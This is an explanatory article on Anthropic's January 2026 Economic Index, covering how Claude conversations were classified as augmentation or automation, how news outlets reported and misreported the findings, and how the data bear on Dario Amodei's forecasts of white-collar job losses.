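# Augmentation and Job Replacement in Reactions to Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index

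## What the January 2026 report measured

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, is a series of reports on what people use Claude for and how they divide the work with it. Claude is a family of AI models that write text and code in reply to written requests. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, develops Claude and sells access to it. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* that society needs information about what AI is doing to the world, and that Anthropic saw the Index as a way to contribute data. Only the companies that provide AI systems can directly see how people use them.

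Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, the fourth in the series, that people worked collaboratively with Claude in slightly more than half of the sampled conversations on Anthropic's chat service. In most of the others, they gave Claude a task to complete. Several news outlets reported that finding alongside a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Whether the finding is evidence against that warning depends first on what Anthropic counted and how.

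### Two samples from one week

The report, published on January 15, 2026, draws on two samples of about one million records each, both from November 13 to 20, 2025.

One sample comes from the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai, the chat service, where a person types a request and reads the reply. These plans mostly serve individuals. The other comes from Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to Claude without anyone at a chat window. Most API customers are businesses and developers who build Claude into their own products. They pay by the amount of text processed instead of a flat subscription (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, September 2025). Requests in the November API sample included writing personalized sales emails, sorting incoming mail into set categories and booking appointments.

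The two samples also use different units. Each Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, while each API record is one prompt and one reply, because API requests carry no data linking them to earlier ones. Neither sample counts people, so a frequent user of Claude.ai can contribute several conversations. This seems to have little effect on the mix of occupations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of the series, found almost the same distribution when counting accounts instead of conversations.

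The January report's data cover a single week in November, from a Thursday to a Thursday, so they include one weekend but cannot show seasonal changes. For the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling every day and found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. It also found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

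### From transcript to statistic

Anthropic's analysts studied these million conversations through Clio, an internal tool in which Claude reads the conversations and the analysts see only totals and general descriptions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works. A Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as its topic, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations and discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again under instructions to leave out private details, and a final automated check deletes any summary that still contains them. In the January report, the minimum for a task within a country was 15 conversations and five accounts.

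Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chat transcripts whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for sorting by topic, but recognizing whether a user is collaborating or delegating is a different and probably harder task. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private data.

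Anthropic matches conversations to work tasks using O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many for Claude to consider at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below, and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude first decides whether the conversation could involve an occupational task. If so, it picks the best broad heading, then the best narrower heading under it, and then a single task. When several occupations share that task, each gets an equal share of the count.

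A request to repair a faulty program, for example, might fall under the task "modifying software to correct errors." That was the most common task in November 2025, making up 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about a tenth of API records. The Claude.ai sample contained more than 3,000 different tasks.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 of these matches by hand. They judged the broad heading acceptable in 95.3% of them, the middle-level heading in 91.3% and the specific task in 86%. Statistics for whole occupational groups are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks. A match identifies the kind of task, not the person's job, so a question about diet is matched to the work of dietitians even if the person asking is planning dinner.

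### Five ways of working with Claude

The finding that the press reported comes from a separate question that Claude answers about each conversation. The prompt that Handa and colleagues published describes five types of interaction and tells Claude to choose the one that appears most often. Claude may also answer "None", and is encouraged to do so when the conversation contains too little information. Anthropic then groups the types into two categories. Automation covers conversations in which the user wants a task completed, and augmentation covers those in which the user learns, works through a task with Claude or has it check something. The examples below follow those in the 2025 paper.

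| Type | Heading | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task, with minimal back-and-forth | Asks Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Has Claude complete a task and reports back on the result | Submits a program that gives an error, then reports the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Asks for a draft marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
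| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for a check on their own work | Submits a database query and asks whether the logic is right |

Feedback loops and task iteration both involve repeated exchange, but feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation. The 2025 prompt distinguishes them by where the feedback comes from. In a feedback loop, the user mainly relays what happened when the output was used, such as an error message. In task iteration, the user applies their own judgment to the draft. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone, which looks like task iteration under the 2025 wording.

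Claude classified 52% of the November conversations on Claude.ai as augmentation and 45% as automation, and 3% fitted neither. Directive conversations made up 32% of the sample, which leaves about 13% for feedback loops, the other type of automation. Because the totals are close, automation would be the larger category if Claude had placed a net four conversations in every hundred under augmentation that belonged under automation.

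Handa and colleagues had people review 150 classified conversations, and the reviewers agreed that Claude had chosen the best of the five labels in 90.7% of them. Mistakes in the remaining 9% would not change the totals if they were equally common in both directions, or if they confused two types under the same heading. Anthropic's privacy policy let the reviewers read only conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and Handa and colleagues acknowledged that these probably differ from ordinary conversations.

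That check also comes from the first report, and the model used for classification has changed since. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the November data, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified the data for the previous report. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues also classified the August conversations with an older model, Sonnet 3.7, and got an automation share of 45%, compared with 49% from Sonnet 4. The January report describes the effects of such switches as modest. A four-point difference is small for most purposes, but it is as large as the whole drop in the automation share between August and November.

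The label also covers only what happens inside the conversation. If a user takes a finished text from Claude and spends an hour rewriting it elsewhere, the conversation still counts as directive. Handa and colleagues therefore thought the true share of augmentation might be higher than their figure. For the same reason, Claude's record cannot establish that anyone used the output.

### The five new measures

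The Index had measured the split between automation and augmentation from the beginning. The January 2026 report added five measures, which Anthropic calls "economic primitives", meaning basic quantities from which researchers can build larger estimates. Claude produces all five by answering nine questions about the transcripts.

The report measured *task complexity* by whether a conversation contained more than one task and by Claude's estimates of how long a competent professional would need without AI and how long the user and Claude needed together. Anthropic wanted this measure because O*NET's descriptions are broad. Debugging, for example, can mean correcting one line or reorganizing a whole program, which have very different implications for the demand for programmers. On Claude.ai, the estimates averaged 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with Claude.

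*Skills* covers how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's reply, which averaged 12.2 years for each. It also covers whether the user could have done the task without help, and Claude estimated that they could in 88% of conversations.

*Purpose* is whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. *Autonomy* is how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, rated from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.4. *Success* is Claude's own assessment of whether it completed the task.

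Claude put the average software development request at 3.3 hours of unaided human work and 13.8 years of schooling, and classified 64% of these requests as work. It put the average request about managing everyday personal life at 1.8 hours and about nine years, and classified 17% of these as work. Both groups had an autonomy score of 3.5.

Appel and colleagues used an example to distinguish autonomy from automation. A user who writes "Translate this paragraph into French" hands over the entire task and expects no discussion, so the request is highly automated. But its autonomy is low, because the paragraph already determines nearly everything about the result and Claude has few decisions to make. Conversely, if someone spent an hour going back and forth with Claude over a business plan but left most of the choices to the model, Claude would classify the conversation as augmentation and give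 it a high autonomy score.

The November samples show the same pattern on a large scale. API traffic was far more automated than Claude.ai traffic, yet Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average. A high automation share can therefore come from many small, tightly specified jobs, and the augmentation category does not measure whether the person made the decisions.

Anthropic checked the new measures only lightly. For Claude.ai, it compared the model's answers with a human researcher's on what Appel and colleagues describe as a small set of transcripts, again from users who had given feedback. For the API, it used internal and artificial data. Neither set is fully representative of real traffic. The team revised or dropped questions that did poorly. For some measures, including success, answers to a simple question matched human ratings better than answers to an elaborate one.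 The team had Claude reason step by step before answering only for the two time estimates and autonomy, where this clearly helped.

The team mainly tested its measures for "directional accuracy", meaning that higher scores go with more of the thing being measured, even if the scores themselves are off. If Claude estimates that one type of prompt takes 14 years of schooling to understand and another takes nine, the first is very probably more demanding. The 14-year estimate may still be wrong, and Appel and colleagues warned that Claude may somewhat underestimate the schooling that many tasks need.

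Claude's time estimates correlate with the time that software engineering tasks actually took, and its schooling estimates are higher for occupations in which more workers hold a bachelor's degree. This outside evidence is enough for comparing one kind of use with another, but it is weak support for treating any single percentage as exact. The support is perhaps weakest for estimates of success, because Claude is grading its own work.

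### What the November data showed

| | Claude.ai | API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 45% | about 75% |
| Directive use alone | 32% | 64% |
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 52% figure for augmentation applies only to Claude.ai. In API traffic, about three-quarters of the records showed automation, and directive requests alone made up 64%, twice the share on Claude.ai. The 52% figure also covers personal matters, which made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, and coursework, which made up 19%. Work accounted for the other 46%.

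Part of the difference between the two channels comes from what Anthropic could observe. Each API record holds a single prompt and reply, so some records are fragments from the middle of a longer exchange and don't show what the user did next. This makes back-and-forth harder for a classifier to detect, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When a company builds Claude into its software, the program usually supplies the material, Claude does the task, and the result goes straight to a customer or to the next program. Appel and colleagues described API use this way in September 2025.

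The data were already somewhat old when the report came out. In a summary published the same day, Anthropic (2026) noted that the sampled conversations ran mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Claude had become substantially more powerful since then with the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The web edition of the report (Anthropic, 2026) cites METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI model can complete half the time. METR's result was two hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about five for Opus 4.5. The November figures don't reflect what people did with the stronger model.

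The report also has no figures on how employment has changed. It has no counts of layoffs, hires or job openings, and no wage records from before and after a company adopted AI. It uses government labor statistics as background, for instance to show how much schooling workers in an occupation have. It projects that AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over a decade, after accounting for Claude's failures, but that projection starts from Claude's estimates of time saved, not any firm's recorded output. Appel and colleagues wrote that the strongest validation of their measures would be their ability to capture differences in labor market outcomes, and they released the data so that outside researchers could look for such differences.

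## How news outlets reported the findings

Much of the coverage of the January report was reassuring. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, published on the day of the release, opened with the claim that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs rather than putting them out of work. Other outlets drew similar conclusions but cited different figures and made several mistakes with them. The previous edition of the Index, released four months earlier, had led to alarming headlines.

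### The argument that AI helps workers

Other findings besides the 52% figure support the reassuring reading. The augmentation share on Claude.ai rose by five percentage points between August and November 2025, and Anthropic found the shift across a broad range of occupational groups. Most of the rise came not from people asking for explanations but from task iteration, such as revising a draft with Claude, in which the person still does part of the job.

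By its own assessment, Claude succeeded in about 60% of API requests for tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but in only about 45% of those for tasks of five hours or more. The success rate fell much more slowly on Claude.ai. Anthropic's trend line fell to 50% at tasks of 3.5 hours in API traffic and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic suggested that conversation might explain the gap, because a person can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. If so, some of Claude's success on long tasks depends on the people using it.

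Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors, told Axios that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on whether the user has the expertise to evaluate it. He added that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, and that "human oversight, direction and iteration is thus that much more valuable." The report cites the economists Gans and Goldfarb, who argue that when AI automates part of a job, the remaining tasks can become more valuable and raise the worker's income, at least until AI automates the whole job.

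The evidence for this argument is uneven. The gap between the two channels does not come from a controlled comparison, because the tasks differ, users choose tasks they expect to work, and each API record contains only one exchange. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. When Anthropic sorted Claude.ai tasks by the schooling they require, the success rate fell only from 70% for tasks below high school level to 66% for college-level tasks, which weakly supports the idea that harder work makes human oversight much more valuable.

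The argument also applies best to people who already know enough to check Claude's work, and less to beginners, whose jobs Amodei had warned about. McCrory, for example, told Goldman (2026) in *Worried about AI taking your job?*, a Fortune newsletter, that he was giving Claude increasingly sophisticated tasks that he might have given to a research assistant, if he had one. Anthropic's classifier might well label such conversations as augmentation, since McCrory can direct and correct the work, but they would not show whether he would otherwise have hired an assistant.

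McCrory later accepted this point. At a forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked him whether a model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The model would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant.

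In January, McCrory was also more cautious than the headlines, telling Axios that the future was uncertain and Goldman that "we don't know what's on the horizon." He expected the ability to delegate to become more important, and mentioned academic evidence that people with better managerial skills get more out of language models. This forecast of more delegation to AI fits poorly with the idea that today's collaborative habits will last.

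### What each outlet emphasized

Axios reported a roughly even split between augmentation and automation, with a slight edge to augmentation. It gave Amodei's full forecast, including the time frame, and wrote that his own company's study painted "a more nuanced picture." It concluded that AI is changing how people work, but that the job apocalypse "is not here yet."

In *Will AI replace jobs?*, Min made the same contrast for Euronews but left out the time frame of Amodei's forecast. Without it, the forecast can look like a claim about the present, which data from November 2025 might refute. Min did explain that Claude's success rate falls on longer and harder tasks, and that this had made Anthropic more cautious about productivity.

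Goldman's newsletter focused on differences between occupations and on the interview with McCrory, and did not give the augmentation share. She pointed out that Anthropic had collected the data before it released Opus 4.5 and Cowork, an AI agent that can read and change files on a user's computer. Fortune illustrated the newsletter with a photograph of Amodei, but Goldman did not mention his warning.

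PYMNTS, a trade publication about payments and commerce, based its headline, *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, on the 52% figure. The article called AI "hardly the job replacer some feared" and described augmentation as users guiding prompts, reviewing outputs and making final decisions. Anthropic's category is broader and includes people who only want an explanation. PYMNTS also took the data as a sign that businesses remain cautious about AI. The report does not measure caution, and most of the API traffic, its main evidence on business use, was automated.

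The AI news site The Decoder led instead with Anthropic's projection for US labor productivity, in *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, without allowing for failures. When it reduced the time saved on each task in line with Claude's success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data. Those are cuts of a third and a little under half, although Anthropic also described the gains as roughly halved.

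The Decoder also reported a lower range of 0.6 to 0.8 points, which assumes that the tasks within a job depend on one another, so the tasks AI cannot speed up hold back the rest. The Decoder left out the opposite case in the same analysis, in which workers can easily shift their time to the tasks that AI speeds up most. In that case, the estimate rises to 2.2–2.6 points, before any allowance for failures. A reader worried about jobs might find the lower numbers comforting, but only because Claude fails often, which could change with better models.

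| Outlet | Headline message | Claude.ai split | Amodei's warning | Says API use is mostly automated | Notable caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | "More evolution than apocalypse" | 52% augmentation | Yes, with time frame | No | Anthropic's commercial interest |
| Goldman (Fortune) | Effect on jobs is "not that simple" | Not given | No | No | Newer Claude products came after the data |
| Min (Euronews) | Answer is "not so straightforward" | 52% augmentation | Yes, without time frame | No | Claude is less reliable on complex tasks |
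| PYMNTS | Most use involves human oversight | 52% to 45% | No | Yes, without a figure | A few tasks account for much of the use |
| The Decoder | Productivity forecast halved | 52% to 45% | No | No | Anthropic does not track AI agents separately |

Only PYMNTS reported that automation was the more common pattern in API traffic. Axios and Min described the sample as two million conversations from Claude's free and paid services, then gave a figure of 52% that came from only the Claude.ai half. Both wrote that the figure applied to the Claude site, but neither mentioned that Anthropic had a very different result for business traffic.

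Anthropic's publicity may have contributed to this, since the summary it released with the report gives the Claude.ai split but not the API split. The full report's introduction mentions that automation dominates API traffic, so a reporter who opened it could have found the result quickly.

The contrast between Amodei and his company's economists continued after January. In *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, published in Fortune in July 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported on an essay in which McCrory argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg saw a sharp tension with Amodei's warnings but did not conclude that McCrory had proved Amodei wrong. McCrory used government labor statistics, which are more direct evidence about jobs than the conversations the press relied on in January.

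### Errors and corrections

Axios wrote that "52% of work" on the Claude site involved augmented tasks, and Min wrote of 52% of "work-related conversations." Both are wrong, because the figure covers all conversations in the Claude.ai sample, and more than half of these were coursework or personal. Augmentation could therefore be the larger category overall but the smaller one in work conversations. For example, if it made up 60% of the coursework and personal conversations, it would make up only about 43% of the work conversations.

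Axios corrected two other details in its story but left "52% of work" unchanged. It had first given the augmentation share as 53% and dated an earlier figure for the spread of AI across jobs to three months before the report instead of early 2025.

A smaller problem is that Axios compared augmentation shares calculated in different ways. It put the January 2025 share at 57%, the figure from the first edition of the Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations sheds light on AI's role* reported that edition's split as 57% to 43%, which leaves out conversations that fit neither category. The January 2026 report gives 56% and 41% for the same period, and Anthropic's summary gives 55% and 41%. Leaving unclassified conversations out of the November 2025 data as well would raise its augmentation share to about 54%. On a consistent basis, the share fell by three or four points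 over the year, not five. Min also described the change as "five percent" when she meant percentage points.

Goldman reported that 44% of jobs could now use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in the last report. Anthropic's figure, which pools the tasks seen in all editions so far, is 49%. The 36% comes from the first edition, not the September one. Axios made a similar dating mistake, which it later corrected. The date matters because a 13-point rise in three months would be more than three times as fast as the same rise in ten. Min gave the right figures and starting date but called the change a 13 percent increase. It was an increase of 13 percentage points, or about 36% in relative terms.

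The error about radiologists matters more for the argument over jobs. Axios and Goldman both said AI would relieve radiologists and therapists of time-consuming tasks, leaving them more time for patients and clients. Axios called this upskilling and described the tasks as rote, back-end work. The report lists radiologists for nearly the opposite reason. Claude had high success rates on their two main tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them, which Anthropic described as the core knowledge work of the job. Claude could not do the hands-on and administrative work.

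The report's example of upskilling is the property manager, who would lose bookkeeping to AI but keep negotiating contracts and dealing with stakeholders. The Decoder reported this example correctly. The report does not use therapists as an example. Since Axios and Goldman both spoke to McCrory and named the same two professions, the examples may have come from him.

The two outlets seem to have merged separate analyses. One estimates how much of a worker's day Claude could handle successfully, and radiologists and data entry workers score high on it. The other removes the tasks that Claude covers and measures whether the remaining tasks require more or less education. By that measure, travel agents, technical writers and several teaching professions are left with less skilled work. Axios gave data entry workers and IT specialists as its examples of deskilling, and Goldman gave the same two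 and travel agents. Of the three, only travel agents are among the report's examples.

Dividing jobs into a deskilled group and an upskilled group also made the result look more balanced than it was. Anthropic found that removing the covered tasks would lower the average skill level of the remaining work in most occupations, and called the exceptions "a rarer few" in its summary. It presented this as an experiment, not a forecast, because employers and workers would adjust in ways the calculation doesn't account for.

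Goldman also reported that McCrory said AI was spreading across the US faster than any major technology in the past century. The report makes the narrower estimate that people in different states will use Claude equally often in two to five years, compared with about half a century for important technologies of the past. Anthropic based this on changes over three months and could not rule out a much slower pace. PYMNTS and The Decoder both explained that the estimate was about differences between states.

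### The opposite headlines of September 2025

The previous edition, published on September 15, 2025, was received very differently. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) began by warning that the findings added to the risk that AI would "upend livelihoods." Landymore's *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI's Effects on Job Market*, on the technology site Futurism, called the results a stark reflection of what businesses intended to do with AI. In Fortune, the headline of Rogelberg's *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z's worst fears about AI* (2025) warned of a "massive threat to entry-level jobs," though Fortune's January newsletter would tell readers that the matter was "not that simple." All three writers also cited Amodei's forecast, this time as a warning that the data seemed to support.

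These stories led with the finding that 77% of API traffic showed automation, while only 12% showed augmentation. Bloomberg correctly described the 77% as a share of companies' usage. Landymore and Rogelberg described it as a share of businesses, as did Shibu (2025) in Entrepreneur magazine's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers*. Anthropic had counted requests, not companies. If one company sent a million automated requests and nine others sent a thousand collaborative ones each, 99% of the traffic would be automated, but only one business in ten would be automating. Anthropic's sample also came from a group of customers who accounted for about half of its API usage.

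Landymore mentioned that automation made up only about half of individuals' use and that the data covered Claude alone. Rogelberg added outside evidence, including a Stanford study of falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, so her case for concern did not depend entirely on the 77% figure, although her headline presented Anthropic's data as the confirmation.

Anthropic itself made the connection to job losses. It wrote in its September summary that the API results suggested "major labor market implications could be on the horizon." Shibu quoted a sentence from the full report about automation "potentially displacing those workers whose roles are most likely to face automation."

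Anthropic's staff, however, declined to give reporters a forecast. McCrory told Rogelberg that the report was not meant to draw conclusions about AI's future effect on the labor market. When Bloomberg asked whether the findings reinforced Amodei's prediction, Sarah Heck, the company's head of external affairs, answered, "We don't know. This data shows something new is happening." According to Claims Journal's reprint of the Bloomberg story, *Anthropic* (2025), McCrory also said it was unclear whether automation had grown because models had improved or because people had become more willing to delegate.

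The tone of the coverage changed much more between September and January than the data did. The automation share fell from 77% to about 75% in API traffic, and from 49% to 45% on Claude.ai. A September article about Claude.ai could have reported an almost even split between automation and augmentation, and a January article about the API could have reported that businesses were still delegating three-quarters of their requests. The headlines were opposite mainly because the September stories led with business use through the API, while the January stories led with consumer use on Claude.ai.

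This probably has a lot to do with what was new each time. The September edition was the first to include API data, and Anthropic's summary gave business use its own section. By January, a similar API result was no longer news, but augmentation had just regained its lead on Claude.ai. The first edition, in February 2025, had covered only Claude.ai, and news coverage of it was also reassuring. The Decoder described AI as more of a helping hand than a replacement. It also wrote that 57% of *users* applied AI to enhance their work, but the figure was a share of conversations. Others later made the same kind of mistake with businesses.

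### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic chooses what to measure, classifies the conversations with its own model and sells the product it is studying. Axios wrote that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors.

That interest does not clearly favor either kind of headline. A company that wants to look revolutionary might welcome the news that businesses hand whole tasks to its model, even if workers find it frightening. It might prefer to stress collaboration when talking to employees who fear for their jobs or politicians who might regulate it. Anthropic has published results of both kinds, as well as some that do little for its sales, such as the lower productivity estimate and a success rate of only 49% in API traffic. This makes it less likely that the company suppresses unwelcome findings, but it does not rule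 out bias in how it designs the measures or selects results for summaries.

In response to such doubts, McCrory told Goldman that Anthropic was committed to releasing the data openly so that economists and policymakers could study what was coming. The January release includes classifications by task, breakdowns by region and the full wording of the questions that Claude answered about each conversation. Outside researchers have already used earlier releases. For instance, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the distinction between automation and augmentation in their study of the labor market.

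With this material, other researchers can check Anthropic's calculations, which helps address any suspicion that it misreports its totals. They can also combine its figures with employment records and criticize its definitions. But they can't reread the conversations, which Anthropic keeps private to protect its users, so they can't test whether Claude labeled the November conversations correctly or whether another model would have put augmentation ahead.

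McCrory has since spoken more openly about the conflict of interest. The Harvard Crimson reported that he said at the September 2026 forum he wanted to help Anthropic understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions. His team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology toward augmenting workers, but he did not know whether that was possible.

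## Dario Amodei's warnings and whether the report contradicts them

In January 2026, reporters compared the 52% figure with a forecast that Amodei had made almost eight months earlier. He has since repeated the forecast, softened it and returned to it in a vaguer form. The story that first reported the forecast also mentioned the finding that reporters later used against it.

### The May 2025 forecast

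In an interview that Axios published on May 28, 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, with losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and similar fields. He described one very possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs."

The word "could" gives no probability, and the story does not define an entry-level job or explain whether a job counts as eliminated when someone leaves and the employer hires no replacement. Whether unfilled jobs count matters because Amodei and others feared that companies would first stop creating positions, then stop refilling them, and then replace workers with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

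The same story cited Anthropic's research as showing that people mainly used AI for augmentation. It said that use in companies would shift toward automation, and quoted Amodei's estimate that this would take "as little as a couple of years or less." The contrast Axios drew in January 2026 was weaker than it looked, because Amodei had assumed from the start that augmentation would come first.

His prediction was also about companies, and most of the API traffic in the January report already showed automation. Anthropic had published no API figures before September 2025, so this doesn't prove a shift toward automation. But even on Claude.ai, augmentation's share had fallen a few percentage points since the first edition of the Index, which came out before the interview.

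Amodei repeated the forecast at an Axios event in September 2025. Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) added that its reporters had spoken privately with 20 chief executives, all of whom said they were scaling back hiring plans because of AI. This fits the process he described, but it is weak evidence, since Axios chose the executives and they were describing plans.

### The argument of the January 2026 essay

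On January 26, 2026, eleven days after the Economic Index report came out, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology," an essay on the risks of AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei stood by the forecast of 50% within one to five years, and that he went no higher because companies adopt new technology slowly.

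The essay's main claim about jobs, which Lichtenberg quoted, is that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans." Past machines took over particular kinds of work, and the people who had done it could move into related jobs. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator saanyaojha summarizes Amodei as arguing that AI affects those related jobs at the same time and is also well suited to the new cognitive jobs that would normally appear. For example, a bookkeeper who retrained as a financial analyst might soon compete with the same system again.

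AI also improves within each field. Coding models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and Amodei sees the same progression in other white-collar work. Displacement would then climb from lower to higher skill levels, and workers would have to learn faster than the models improve. He fears a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people who share a similar level of general cognitive ability rather than a former profession.

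A common reply to Amodei's warnings is that customers will still want to deal with people. CXM World's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks* quotes Amodei's answer that his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. One family's experience cannot establish how many patients would give up human care. His stronger point is that the jobs that depend on human contact would have to provide work "for nearly everyone in the labor market."

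The claim that AI is a *general* substitute is easier to dispute. In the January report, Claude still failed more often on long tasks. As long as AI has gaps like this, workers can move toward the tasks it does badly. Amodei expects the gaps to close, but the report can't show whether they will, because its data predate Anthropic's stronger models.

### A softer tone in May, then another warning in June

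*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Amodei as more hopeful at an Anthropic event on financial services on May 5, 2026, where he appeared with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive.

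He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In the same way, if AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy much more of it.

This doesn't necessarily save jobs. If each lawyer becomes ten times as productive, the number of lawyers stays the same only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If they buy five times as much, half the lawyers are no longer needed. The remark is therefore compatible with his original forecast. He also warned that companies could choose to produce the same amount with fewer people, which leads to layoffs, and that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause a "big disruption."

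Lichtenberg pointed out that beginners might gain little from higher demand, since AI could take over the document review that first-year lawyers do. He suggested that Amodei may have changed his tone because new evidence changed his mind, or because his earlier warnings had become too risky for Anthropic while it was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing possible regulation.

Amodei returned to the warning in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite all efforts to prevent it, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." He denied being a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and companies to have time to prepare. He also called for better official data, wage insurance (payments to people who have to take a lower-paying job), tax incentives for employers to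 keep staff and, if the losses proved large and permanent, a basic income.

The June passage on jobs gives no percentage or date. It puts more weight on how long the losses would last, which is separate from how high unemployment would rise, since a sharp rise can pass once people find other work. It is also harder to test, because "a decent possibility" allows for the losses never happening, and if they didn't, Amodei could credit the policies he had recommended. The May 2025 version is more useful for judging him because it has numbers and a deadline.

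### Why the November data could not settle the matter

Amodei's range of one to five years, counted from the interview, runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The January report covers one week, six months before that period began, while his forecast depends on how quickly AI and its use will change. An augmentation share of 52% therefore doesn't show whether there will be mass unemployment in 2029. For the same reason, the API figures couldn't support Amodei's forecast, as the September 2025 headlines suggested they did.

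But if no data from before 2030 could count against Amodei's forecast, none could support it either, and governments would have little reason to act on it in the meantime. Lichtenberg argued in July 2026 that, at the pace Amodei had described, unemployment among the most exposed workers should already have begun to diverge from that of other workers. This test is reasonable, but it works best if job losses build up steadily, and Axios had reported in 2025 a common expectation that the change would come "gradually and then suddenly." A proper test therefore needs some idea of what each year would look like if the forecast were right.

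### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns assumptions about AI into paths for US growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Anthropic published it in September 2026, and McCrory is one of its five authors. The paper describes three scenarios and gives no probabilities for them.

The model divides workers into two groups. The first is cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up 62% of employment. In the model, AI can do some of the tasks in these occupations but none in the second group, which includes electricians and construction workers. The model calculates how much of the economy's work involves AI by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use it for them. The estimates for mid-2026 are 14% and 10%, so AI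 was involved in only about 1.4% of the work. All three scenarios start from that figure.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
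| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

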